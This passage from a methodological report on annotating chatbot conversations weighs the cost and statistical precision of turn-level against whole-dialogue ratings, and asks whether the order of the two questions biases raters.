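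| Turn ratings on all 100 | 1,990 minutes (33.2 hours) |
| Both labels on all 100 | 2,270 minutes (37.8 hours) |

The first plan takes about a third of the time of rating every turn, so at $20 an hour it costs $226 instead of $663. The cost of the second plan includes the ratings that reveal disputes. Amazon's annotators differed by more than one point in 14% to 21% of cases. If raters differ that often here, there would be about enough disputed conversations to fill the 20 places.

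The saving depends on how many qualities are rated. Rating the turns of one conversation takes about 2.5 minutes per quality, so a developer who wants only one quality could have all 100 conversations rated in a little over four hours, and leaving out 80 of them would save little.

The first plan also yields only about 300 rated replies instead of 1,500. If the 20 conversations are a random sample, the dialogue ratings on the other 80 can make up for some of this. Let ρ be the correlation between a conversation's average turn rating and its dialogue rating, and let s² be the variance of the average turn rating between conversations. The variance of the estimated average turn rating is then about

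s² × [(1 − ρ²)/20 + ρ²/100]

With ρ at 0.5, the value found when one annotator gave both labels to Alexa chats, the plan is as precise as turn ratings on 25 conversations. Its 280 minutes of dialogue rating replace turn ratings on five conversations, which would take about 100 minutes. With ρ at 0.9, the plan is as precise as turn ratings on 57 conversations, and the same 280 minutes replace about 12 hours of turn rating, saving about seven and a half hours. The dialogue ratings save time only when ρ is above about 0.72.

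Dialogue ratings are a useful cheap substitute for turn ratings only where the two labels mostly agree. Where they disagree, dialogue ratings are worth collecting because they record something the turn ratings leave out.

### Which question comes first

Amazon's and *InterMT*'s annotators both scored the individual turns before the whole conversation. This order helps because they have read every reply by the time they rate the conversation. But they may then average their turn scores to get the overall rating, in which case the dialogue label would add little. For example, if an annotator gave a clarifying question a 2 because it delivered nothing, averaging would lower the rating of a conversation that the question had improved.

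Scoring turns first does not always have this effect. Mehri and Eskenazi's raters judged replies first and preferred Meena's to the humans', but they still rated the human conversations higher. They judged only three replies per conversation, however, which may have made it easier to form a fresh impression of the whole.

Asking for the overall rating first keeps the turn marks from influencing it, but the overall rating may then influence the turn marks. A rater who has already given the Georgia conversation 2 out of 5 may mark down the packing advice too, and the developer could then not tell where the fault was. Raters who give an overall rating straight after reading may also give more weight to the last turns.

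Neither team compared the two orders, though either could by assigning the order at random. If overall ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 conversations in each order would be enough to detect a shift of about 0.4 points four times out of five. Detecting a shift of 0.2 points would take 400 conversations in each order, which is about 300 hours of rating at the Emory speeds.

Having different people assign the turn and dialogue labels avoids the problem and takes little extra time, since a separate dialogue rater adds 2.8 minutes to the 19.9 that the turn rater already spends. But then a gap between the labels may reflect a difference between the two people instead of a difference between the individual replies and the whole conversation.

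A rater could also rate the whole conversation both before and after scoring its turns. Suppose a reader first gives the Georgia conversation a 4, looks up the railway while scoring turn 3, and then lowers her rating to 2. The developer then has one overall rating that the turn scores did not influence and another that takes the missing railway into account. If she had made the same change without learning any new fact, that would suggest that scoring the turns had influenced her overall rating.
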